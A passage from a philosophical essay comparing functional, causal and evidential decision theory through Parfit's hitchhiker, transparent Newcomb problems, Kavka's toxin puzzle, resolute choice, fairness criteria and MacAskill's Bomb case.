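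The objection also applies to a familiar argument for FDT. Followers of CDT who expect to meet good predictors would, if they could, turn themselves into agents who pay the driver and leave the thousand dollars they can see. But if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, these agents choose irrationally when they pay. If it isn't, the fact that CDT recommends becoming such an agent is no evidence that paying is rational.

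Gauthier later stopped relying on S and argued for G directly. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. A demon might reward people for believing that only people called Bertie who are wearing a pink bow tie act rationally. Believing this would then be in their interest, but the belief would still be false. Gauthier agreed that such a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

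A more modest argument avoids Kagan's objection. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule is self-recommending, meaning that someone who follows it would choose it as the rule for a series of decisions. Meacham shows that EDT fails this test when the boxes are transparent. Before looking, a follower of EDT rates always one-boxing, whatever the boxes contain, above always following EDT. Meacham treats this as a reason to look for another rule, but does not infer that the rule an EDT follower would choose must be correct. So the first premise of the commitment argument can count against CDT and EDT even if the transfer premise is false.

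### Assurances that work and threats that fail

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier no longer asks whether a disposition is worth having, and he proposes a test that Parfit's paper, finished in 1994, does not discuss. Someone who has given a sincere assurance should honour it if, when the time comes, he expects honouring it to leave him better off than giving no assurance would have. If he expects to be worse off, the assurance was foolish and he may ignore it. It doesn't matter that he could have struck a better bargain. A buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth more than $100 to him.

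The traveller passes this test easily. After paying he is $1,000 poorer, but without a sincere assurance he would almost certainly have died.

Threats normally fail this test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share a lane, and one plans to stop helping with its upkeep. The other threatens to let the lane go to ruin, although he would rather maintain it alone. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it. So he should not carry it out, and if he knows this in advance, he can't make the threat sincerely. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out failed nuclear threats, but he gives up that defence here.

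An assurance has succeeded by the time it requires someone to act against his own interests, while a threat has failed. The traveller pays because he was rescued, whereas the threat-ignorer dies because his companion threatened him anyway. In its original form, the fatal threat therefore applies to commitments that fail, including the refusals of blackmail that FDT recommends, and not to the ordinary case of a rescued traveller.

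Parfit's altered story is harder to dismiss. Gauthier allows people to adopt policies of making or resisting threats, and to carry out a costly part of a policy if they are still better off than they would have been without it. A threat-ignorer who would have died years ago without the policy meets this condition. Gauthier's new test, like (B), then seems to imply that it is rational to die for the coconut.

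The new test also differs from policy-level choice when luck is involved. Gauthier imagines a farmer whose neighbour will help with his harvest only if he gives an unconditional assurance of help in return. Mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while working alone is worth 5. Committing himself is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance leaves him with 0, which is worse than 5, so Gauthier's test doesn't require him to honour it. The neighbour can foresee this. Helping the farmer is worth 10 to the neighbour if the farmer returns the help and 0 if he doesn't, which averages 8. Working alone is worth 9, so the neighbour refuses, and the farmer gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

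An agent who ranks policies would honour the assurance even when unlucky, and would average 6.4. Gauthier once recommended this. He changed his mind because bad luck is new information about how the plan turned out, and an agent who honours the assurance anyway ignores it. He concedes that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time.

### Intending to drink the toxin

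In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) separates intending from doing. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether he has the intention, and if he does, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning. He is then free to change his mind. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill him if he does not drink, and tricks such as hypnosis.

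He would get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but he has no reason to drink it. Kavka argues that this makes the intention very hard or impossible to form, because people base their intentions on reasons for the act itself, much as they base their beliefs on evidence. He can't form the intention while planning to drop it in the morning, since someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

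Gauthier reasons in the opposite direction, from the intention to the act. For a million dollars, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into one's mouth. Getting the same money just by making up one's mind must be better, because it avoids the unpleasant night. He concludes that since forming the intention is rational, so is drinking. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

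This is the transfer premise again, and it is open to the same reply. An opponent can agree that making up one's mind to drink would be excellent but deny that this gives one any reason to drink. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments that a rational intention makes the act rational: Gauthier's argument from self-interest and one that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

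The toxin puzzle matches the hitchhiker problem only if the driver detects whether the traveller is sincere, rather than forecasting what he will do. In Kavka's story, the person hopes to learn that past winners drank the toxin, but a private investigator reports either that nobody has had the offer before or that past winners drank less often than past losers. If the second report is true, people who would drink are less likely to get the money than people who wouldn't, so an agent who ranked policies by that record would not drink. By Gauthier's test, someone who has sincerely formed the intention to drink should still do so, because he is better off than if he had never formed it. Commitment and policy-level choice therefore support the same act only when the reward goes to people who will perform it.

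### Resolute choice

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), a resolute hitchhiker adopts the plan to ride and then pay while he is in the desert, and he pays in the city because he adopted it. The theory falls between accepting only time-consistent plans, which rules out that plan, and policy-level choice, which has him pay whether or not he ever made a plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even if it conflicts with one's present preferences. She observes that if rational people can be resolute, contracts and penalties may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of cooperation.

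It is hard to explain why having made a plan should still matter once the plan has brought its benefit. Verbeek describes a modern Ulysses who decides to walk straight home from the office, though he knows he will want to join his friends when he passes their bar. Verbeek thinks the decision gives him a reason to walk on, because he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make with his friends calling to him. The traveller has no such grounds, because in the city his preferences and information are what he expected them to be, and nobody is hurrying him.

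John Broome's account of decisions gives the traveller even less reason to pay. According to Broome, someone who decides to do something is rationally required either to do it or to give up the decision. The traveller can meet this requirement by changing his mind.

Verbeek objects that decisions sometimes do create new reasons. A mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides to toss a coin, heads for Peter and tails for Jane. She could have assigned the sides the other way round, but once she has decided and the coin has come up tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane. Her decision created that reason by settling what a fair procedure was. A traveller who cares only about his life and his money gets no comparable reason from deciding to pay. If his plan gives him any reason, it must be because people who carry out such plans do better, which Gauthier argued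 and Parfit denied.

### The Binding Principle

If the transfer premise is false, CDT and EDT give the right advice in the city, but their followers still die in the desert. One defence of the theories is that their followers' circumstances are at fault.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make this defence in a different setting. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. She can safely eat any finite number, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off eating any given piece than not. If she can't bind herself and is sure that each choice has no influence on the later ones, she eats every piece and loses the Garden. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 and expulsion costs 10, so she ends up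 9 worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve makes no mistake. They compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising on one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Rational people in Eve's position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

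Meacham draws from this the Binding Principle, which says that if a counterintuitive result of a theory arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, it does not count against the theory. Those whose argument he was interpreting confirmed to him that this was what they meant. By "binding" they mean having an extra option that leads directly to the outcome of a chosen plan. Greater willpower would not help, because an agent who used it to do something his decision theory forbids would no longer be following that theory.

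In the hitchhiker problem, the principle excuses both CDT and EDT, because followers of either would bind themselves to pay if the driver let them. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it excuses EDT, because EDT's followers would bind themselves before looking, but it does not excuse CDT if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born.

Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, where a man must choose between two cities and Death has probably foreseen his choice. If the man had a randomizing device that Death couldn't predict, he could survive half the time, but he doesn't have one. A theory that does poorly without the device is not excused by the fact that it would do well with one. Similarly, telling a stranded traveller that he would be fine with an enforceable contract describes a different problem from the one he faces.

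Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because a traveller who follows his own cohesive decision theory gets home without a contract. A defender of CDT will reply that the act cohesive decision theory recommends is irrational. Meacham's conclusion allows for this disagreement, since he counts the deaths in the desert as a disadvantage to weigh and not as a refutation. He also admits that cohesive decision theory has disadvantages of its own. It would recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar because going and not drinking is the best plan, even though she expects to start drinking once she is there.

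### Someone who is already safe

Suppose the driver found the traveller unconscious, used a reliable method to predict that he would pay, and took him to the city for that reason. He wakes up there, learns what happened, and considers for the first time whether to pay. He has given no assurance and made no plan.

Gauthier's 1994 test doesn't require the traveller to pay, because keeping the money is compatible with everything he has done. He also has no plan to be resolute about. Meacham points out that Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, unlike his own, rely on an earlier commitment. On the disposition views, the answer depends on the traveller's history. If he had already acquired a disposition to repay people who rescue him, and the driver took him because of it, (B) supports acting on it. If he never had one, her forecast was mistaken and he has no such disposition to act on.

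The commitment argument applies to this traveller only if we add a stronger transfer premise, namely that if it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, then it is rational to perform it. But this premise is very close to what policy-level theories assert, and anyone who doubts that the traveller should pay will doubt it for the same reasons. It therefore cannot support those theories independently.

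The unconscious traveller's position is unusual for a hitchhiker but common in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent may first hear of the game while looking at a million dollars. The predictor needs no promise from the agent and may never have met him. The commitment argument therefore gives more support to keeping a sincere promise to pay the driver than to leaving the thousand dollars behind.

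### Keeping faith with one's past self

A 2026 proposal drops the claim that paying is rational. On this view, decision theory still determines which acts are rational, while updateless theories offer advice on how people should commit their future selves to act irrationally. The central idea is a single, general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver out of loyalty to his past self. In practice he acts as FDT recommends, but he need not believe that his choice has any bearing on what a predictor has already done. People do something similar on a small scale when they resolve in the evening to get up early and then do so.

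The proposal's proponent offers it mainly to make such behaviour easier to understand, and thinks a full defence would have to address the metaphysical questions the proposal avoids. The proponent also accepts Parfit's main point, that it can be rational to become disposed to do something but irrational to do it. One critic objected that this concedes too much before anyone has shown that a single standard of rationality can't cover both the commitment and the act.

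The proponent calls the general commitment good by definition and recommends making it as soon as possible. The case is strong for someone who has yet to meet a predictor. But a traveller who first considers the commitment at the cash machine could do better by committing himself starting tomorrow. Future drivers would treat him just as well, and he would keep today's $1,000. The proponent replies that hardly anyone has yet been predicted closely enough for such exceptions to matter. That may be true in ordinary life, but in both of these problems the prediction has already happened.

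A traveller who committed to paying years ago may still wonder at the cash machine why he should honour his past self's commitment. If he values honouring it at more than $1,000, both CDT and EDT already recommend paying, as they do for a traveller who hates to break a promise. If he doesn't, paying is irrational under the proposal, and he will pay only if the commitment really changed him.

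## Which agents do better, and by what measure

The commitment argument has little force for someone who first hears of the game while looking at a million dollars. Another argument for leaving the thousand applies to him because it appeals only to results. People who would give up the thousand usually get the million or the ride, and people who would keep it usually don't. Decision theorists call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the one-boxers' taunt.

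Yudkowsky and Soares call their version the argument from utility. They imagine a parent learning that their beloved daughter follows FDT. They argue that the parent should be pleased, whichever decision theory the parent defends, because people who follow FDT get more of what they want. If some other theory were correct, they suggest, parents might have to keep their children from learning it.

### What explains the results

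One version of the argument uses the rule that an act is rational if and only if it has the highest average return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this rule begs the question in the original problem, since an act's average return is just its value under EDT. In the transparent problem the rule doesn't even favour one-boxing, because taking both boxes has the higher return once the agent has seen that box B is full.

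Wells therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Adapted to the transparent problem, it goes as follows:

1. Agents who would leave the visible thousand are richer, on average, than agents who follow CDT or EDT.
2. The best explanation is that leaving the thousand is rational and taking it is irrational.
3. So leaving the thousand is rational.

As Wells notes about the original problem, the difference in wealth follows from the description of the game, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The dispute is over what explains the difference.

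### Why evidentialists lose too

Many evidentialists argue against CDT by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer in the original problem. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But when the boxes are transparent, evidentialists take both and end up as poor as causalists. People who one-box because one-boxers get rich may therefore not be evidentialists. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes were evidentialists. After some discussion, many of these one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

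Wells describes a game called Viewcomb in which the agent can look into box B for free or pay a small fee to choose without looking. A causalist looks and takes both boxes. An evidentialist pays the fee and takes only box B. A third player looks and still takes only box B. If the fee is $1,000 and the predictor is 90% reliable, the causalist averages $101,000, the evidentialist $899,000 and the third player $900,000. The evidentialist can cite his higher average winnings as an argument against the causalist, but the third player can use the same argument against both.

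An evidentialist might reply that he only meant to compare people who have the same evidence. When box B is closed, the comparison includes everyone who plays, and one-boxers are richer. Once he has seen a full box, it includes only people who have also seen one, and among them two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. This reply is consistent, but it weakens his case against CDT. If he can leave out players whose boxes he knows differ from his, a causalist can ask why he shouldn't also leave out players whose boxes differ from his in the original problem, where he can't see the contents.

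### Riches for the irrational

David Lewis, who favoured two-boxing, answered the taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers aren't rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and there were no millions for them to take when they chose. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred the term "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

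His reply is especially clear when the boxes are transparent. A follower of CDT who finds box B empty can see that the million isn't there and takes the thousand, as a follower of FDT would. This agent is poor because of what he would have done with a full box, a choice he never got to make. The rare follower of CDT who finds the million and takes both boxes is the richest player in the game. So taking the visible thousand doesn't make anyone in this problem poorer, although being disposed to take it when box B is full does.

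Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward irrationality. A predictor could enrich exactly those people who always choose the alphabetically first act. That rule does badly almost everywhere else, so its success there is no evidence for it. But two-boxers can't explain why one-boxers are rich by assuming that leaving the thousand is irrational, because that is the question at issue. One-boxers can't assume that it is rational either.

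### Unequal opportunities

Wells offers an explanation meant to avoid this circle. In a game called Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in box B if she judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer despite leaving $1,000 behind each time, because Blue has opportunities that Green lacks.

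According to Wells, the same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with it usually get a chance to win the million, and people without it usually don't. Wells concludes that differences in wealth are evidence about the quality of people's choices only if everyone had the same opportunities. A coin-toss game meets this condition. A box contains a $6,000 cheque if a fair coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails, and players can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average and those who pay lose $2,000, a difference due only to their choices.

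But eye colour has nothing to do with how someone chooses, whereas the predictor in the transparent problem decides whether to fill the box by predicting what the player would do if it were full. To give everyone the same opportunities, the predictor would have to ignore that prediction, and a follower of FDT would then take both boxes like everyone else. Wells's condition therefore excludes the cases in which leaving the thousand makes a player richer. Two-boxers will say that this is why those cases prove nothing, while one-boxers will say that the condition is too strict.

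Wells also uses the condition to turn the taunt against EDT, by adding a predictor and a light to the coin-toss game. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box holds the invoice and she expects him to pay for it. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is perfect, an evidentialist who looks will always pay for the box:

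| | Average result under EDT if he pays $3,000 | Average result under EDT if he takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Before he looks, he would rather take the box for free, so he pays $2,000 to avoid the light. He loses $1,000 on average, while a causalist gains $1,000. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* objects, following Arif Ahmed, that the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do and so don't face the same problem. Either way, the case is no threat to FDT, because a coin determines what is in the box, whatever the agent's policy. A follower of FDT therefore looks at the light and takes the box for free.

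### Two ways of counting

Suppose 200 people play the transparent game. Half would leave the thousand if they saw a full box, and the other half follow CDT. The predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

| | Players who see a full box | Players who see an empty box | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave the thousand | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, $1,000 | $990,010 |
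| Follow CDT | 1 person, $1,001,000 | 99 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Among people who see a full box, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more than the others, while everybody who sees an empty box gets the same amount. Yet followers of CDT are far poorer on average, because almost all of them see an empty box. This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better in every subgroup but worse overall.

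Whether a medical study should compare subgroups or totals depends on what it is testing and what produced the subgroups. If some patients were sicker before treatment, the study should compare patients who were equally sick. But if the treatment made some patients sicker, comparing only equally sick patients would hide part of its effect. In the transparent problem, the predictor fills the box before the player acts, so a test of the act should compare players with the same contents. What she puts in the box depends on the player's policy, so a test of the policy should include everyone who enters. Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which test shows whether taking the thousand is rational.

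Schwarz prefers to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He says selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that measure than selfish followers of FDT, although he admits he can't prove his test is the better one. Demski disagrees in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do over that whole process.

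In Parfit's hitchhiker, we can compare either the travellers who reach the city or everyone who breaks down in the desert. Counting only those who reach the city leaves out most people who would refuse to pay, because they die in the desert, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "stacked high with the corpses of such agents". Including everyone corrects this omission, but it also counts deaths that the rescued traveller knows he has escaped.

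A badly chosen comparison can make a pointless act look useful. In a case from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner named John. They show him a light twice, erasing his memory in between. Each light is 90% likely to be red if they are going to torture him and 90% likely to be green if they aren't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. Paying can't save him, and the extra red lights it produces carry no new information. But in one version of the case, if he pays whenever he sees red, a red light implies about an 87% chance of torture instead of 90%, so EDT recommends paying. Paying lowers the rate of torture per red light without lowering the rate per person.

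### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on his behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone one-boxes. It would be unfair if she scanned a player's brain and punished him for following CDT. They don't claim that FDT does best in every problem, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT.

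Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this definition of fairness is informal and that they don't know how to make it precise. In one of their examples, someone has a copy of a particular follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original always loses, although the punisher responds only to what people do. They think the fair comparison would be with a follower of CDT who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one that is unfair to another. They would like a formal criterion of fairness so that people could test their claim about FDT systematically.

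Schwarz objects that "depends" has no neutral reading in this definition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causalists can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

In the transparent problem, a player who finds box B empty gets only $1,000 because of what he would have done if it had been full. The problem is therefore fair only if his behaviour "in the problem at hand" includes what he would do in a situation he isn't in. The definition of fairness in the draft that Schwarz refereed explicitly included counterfactual behaviour, but anyone using that definition has to decide which situations belong to the same problem.

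In Newcomb's Revenge, a game from Schwarz's post on binding, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she thinks the player would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone has reason to take both boxes in the new game, and those who do get $1,001,000 if they would two-box in the original and $1,000 if they would one-box. Schwarz thinks this is just as fair as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it unfair, because the payoff depends on what players would do in a different problem. But someone who treats seeing a full box and seeing an empty box as separate problems can make the same complaint about transparent Newcomb.

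A commenter on the post replies that people often judge each other's character and decide whether to trust them, but rarely meet demons like this one. If so, one-boxers may do better in ordinary life even if both games are equally fair. Schwarz suspects that such problems seem common only when one assumes that people care just about money or pleasure, not about other people or doing the right thing.

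### A case where followers of FDT live worse

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that a follower of FDT would have children and be miserable, while a follower of CDT in the same position would stay childless and live well.

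The case resembles the transparent Newcomb problem. The man already knows that he exists, just as the player already sees the million, and FDT tells both of them to give something up anyway. But the predictor fills the box because of what this player would do, whereas the father wasn't trying to predict his son. An engineer designing an agent for the transparent game would want it to leave the thousand, but one designing the son would want him to follow CDT, since he would then both exist and have a good life.

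The Procreation case is therefore an objection to counting logical dependence when evaluating policies, not to choosing policies in general. An agent who ranked policies only by their causal effects would stay childless, because his policy could not affect what his father did.

Some commenters on Schwarz's post deny that the case is coherent. They argue that the father would have the same reason to have a child only if his own existence had depended on the same choice, and so on back through the generations. If the father's reasons were different, the two decisions may not be linked in the way FDT requires. Schwarz replies that the son needs only a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. He says he is willing to be corrected if someone can show exactly how FDT applies here.

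Another commenter objects that the comparison is unfair because the two theories' followers face different payoffs. If followers of FDT stayed childless, they would never have existed, while followers of CDT can stay childless and have a good life. This is much like Wells's complaint about unequal opportunities, but it defends FDT. If the objection excuses FDT for doing badly in Procreation, a two-boxer can ask why it doesn't also excuse CDT in the transparent problem, where followers of CDT rarely get the chance to take the million.

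### Judging acts, agents and procedures

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success without distinguishing them. Sometimes they ask how rich followers of FDT become, sometimes what an agent would earn on average by facing one problem repeatedly, and sometimes how the agent would do in worlds other than its own. He distinguishes between judging acts, agents and the procedures agents use to decide. A standard for judging acts may not be a good procedure for choosing them. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but players who want to win follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

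He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are usually asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over a lifetime. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so they could be correct even if FDT were the best procedure to follow.

The best procedure also depends on the circumstances. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that his daughter followed some other theory. MacAskill also imagines that long-dead predictors have filled opaque boxes for her. If the parent didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. So the beloved-daughter thought experiment favours FDT only if the parent doesn't already know what she has been given. MacAskill adds that in practice nobody could calculate expected utilities at every moment, so the best procedure would consist mostly of rough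 rules.

MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which judges acts, characters and everything else by their expected effects. On this view, the rescued traveller acts rightly if he keeps the $1,000, even though it is better to be the kind of person who would pay. Like Parfit, MacAskill separates the disposition from the act, so he can explain why payers do better without concluding that paying is rational. Inferring that paying is rational from the payers' success would require something like the transfer premise.

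### Selection among fixed types

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hopes to settle the question empirically rather than by philosophical argument. He simulates 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent plays the transparent Newcomb game 100 times, with a high reward of 10,000 and a low reward of 1,000. Before each game, the agent gives off a signal that the predictor uses to predict, with 99% accuracy, what the agent would do if it saw both rewards. The predictor provides the high reward only if she expects the agent to leave the low one.

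At the end of each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring those who earned the most, and removes 1%, favouring those who earned the least. It also assigns a random type to 0.1% of the population. With accuracy p, the average payoffs are:

FDT: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 9,910

CDT: (1 − p) × 11,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,100

Followers of FDT thus earn about nine times as much, and they quickly take over. Even when everyone starts with CDT, random changes of type introduce a few followers of FDT, and after 200 generations the population looks the same as one that started evenly split.

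Topper then ran six simulations of 500 generations each, with random rewards of up to 1,000,000 and random predictor accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly came to dominate in three of them, the least accurate of which had an accuracy of 68.9%. When the predictor is too inaccurate for the given rewards, followers of FDT also take both rewards, so they have no advantage over followers of CDT.

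These results follow from the payoff formulas, and Lewis could have accepted them all. The program reproduces agents according to their total winnings, so it compares everyone who enters the game, not just those who see both rewards. If every agent found both rewards regardless of type, those who still left the low one would earn 10,000 while the others earned 11,000, and they would gradually disappear. CDT would also spread if the demon from Newcomb's Revenge replaced the predictor.

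Selection also favours theories equally when they lead to the same behaviour. Topper left EDT out of the competition, but its followers would have earned as much as followers of CDT. An agent who left the low reward out of habit, or because he followed updateless EDT, would have done as well as a follower of FDT. The simulation shows that the disposition to leave the low reward is advantageous when predictors can detect it, but not whether an agent who already sees both rewards has reason to act on that disposition, because each agent's type fixes what he does.

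The model also has no agents who can fake the signal. An agent who looked to the predictor like someone who would leave the low reward, but then took both, would earn 0.99 × 11,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10,900 on average. That is 990 more than an FDT agent earns, so such impostors would spread until predictors learned to recognize them.

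## Acting against what one can see

A policy can earn more on average than any other and still require an act that the agent can see will harm him. Leaving a visible thousand dollars behind is a mild example. Critics of functional decision theory have looked for cases with far greater harm. The best known is Bomb, which MacAskill introduced in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

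MacAskill starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy. When an agent is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would bring, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility". There are no probabilities to weigh, so finding that action requires no theory of expected utility.

In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict his choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that he would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted that he would take Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she told him that she had predicted Right and therefore put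 the bomb in Left. The agent is happy and alone in the universe. He knows that he will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice, so he has no reason to take Left to protect his reputation.

According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If the agent's decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so there would be no bomb and he would save the $100 that followers of CDT and EDT pay. But the agent can see the bomb and knows what will happen whichever box he takes. By Guaranteed Payoffs, he should take Right, so MacAskill concludes that FDT is wrong and finds its advice here much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

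One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything he observes. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to his evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same conclusion.

A defender of FDT can reject the principle. In a comment on the critique, Demski replies that the two sides disagree about what maximizing utility means. A follower of FDT could say that CDT and EDT are the theories that fail in Bomb, because their followers nearly always pay $100 that an agent disposed to take Left would nearly always keep. Schwarz reaches the same impasse with a different example, in which a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain that he will never be in a similar position again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, but admits that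 neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

### What taking Left is worth in advance

Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and that he takes Left for free whenever it is empty. Let D be the loss in dollars that he considers as bad as burning to death. His expected losses are:

Left on seeing the bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D

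Right on seeing the bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death counts as worse than losing $10²⁶. The world economy produces roughly $10¹⁴ a year, so $10²⁶ is about a trillion years of output.

Since nobody could have that much money, it is easier to ask whether the agent would accept a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death to save $100. People accept much larger risks of death to save less, for instance when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. Someone who would not accept any risk of burning, for any sum, should plan to take Right, as FDT also recommends. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a critic can replace the bomb with a lesser harm that the agent would accept a tiny risk of.

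One commenter on MacAskill's critique suspects that people misjudge Bomb because it combines a minute probability with a horrible death, and suggests replacing the bomb in Left with a $1,000 fine. The predictor can then be much less accurate, since taking Left is the better policy whenever her error rate is below one in eleven. If she errs 1% of the time, an agent who would take Left on seeing the fine loses $10 on average, and one who would take Right loses $99. An agent who sees the fine and takes Left still pays $1,000 when he could have paid $100. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as taking the bomb does, but he loses an extra $900 instead of dying.

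### The empty box

The same objection arises in a version of the transparent Newcomb problem that involves no death or enormous number. In this version, the predictor fills box B if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing box B empty. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 if box B is empty and to take both boxes if it is full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this policy averages $990,990, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

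One in a hundred agents with the best policy will find box B empty. Such an agent can see a thousand dollars in the other box, but his policy is to take only box B, so he goes home with nothing. An agent who leaves the thousand when box B is full still gets a million.

Schwarz uses an empty box to attack the way FDT evaluates acts. The box is ordinary, and nothing the agent does now can affect its contents. In English, it is natural to say that if the agent took only that box, he would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Schwarz reads parts of their paper, hold that the agent would find a million dollars. Schwarz allows that such a sentence can have a "backtracking" reading, on which one reasons from the act back to what the predictor must have foreseen. But he thinks the ordinary reading is much more salient when the predictor is less reliable.

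This objection also depends on the fill rule. Under the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an FDT follower who finds box B empty takes the thousand.

### A bet that lost

Demski compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who accepted a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, says that condemning FDT over Bomb is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. We should judge their decision by what they knew when they boarded.

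These comparisons support the policy of taking Left, but they don't show that the agent should carry it out. The gambler and the passengers have nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still take Right and live. He is more like a passenger who finds a parachute while the plane is falling. The passenger's decision to board was reasonable, but it gives him no reason not to use the parachute.

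Vaniver's other example does give the loser a choice. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, her $2 against the agent's $1. If the agent wins, she pays only if she predicted that he would have paid after losing. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would pay averages:

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

An agent who would back out neither receives nor pays anything, so his average gain is zero. Guaranteed Payoffs requires the loser to back out, so someone known to follow the principle can't make such a bet, which is a real disadvantage of following it. But a critic can say of the bet what Parfit said of the hitchhiker, that it is good to be the kind of person who pays and still irrational to pay.

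Demski traces the disagreement to what each side counts as the same decision problem. Suppose two men each see a bomb in Left and can each take Right safely for $100. A predictor placed one bomb, and a careless engineer forgot the other. A follower of CDT or EDT would say the men face the same choice, but a follower of FDT would take Right if the engineer forgot the bomb and Left if the predictor placed it.

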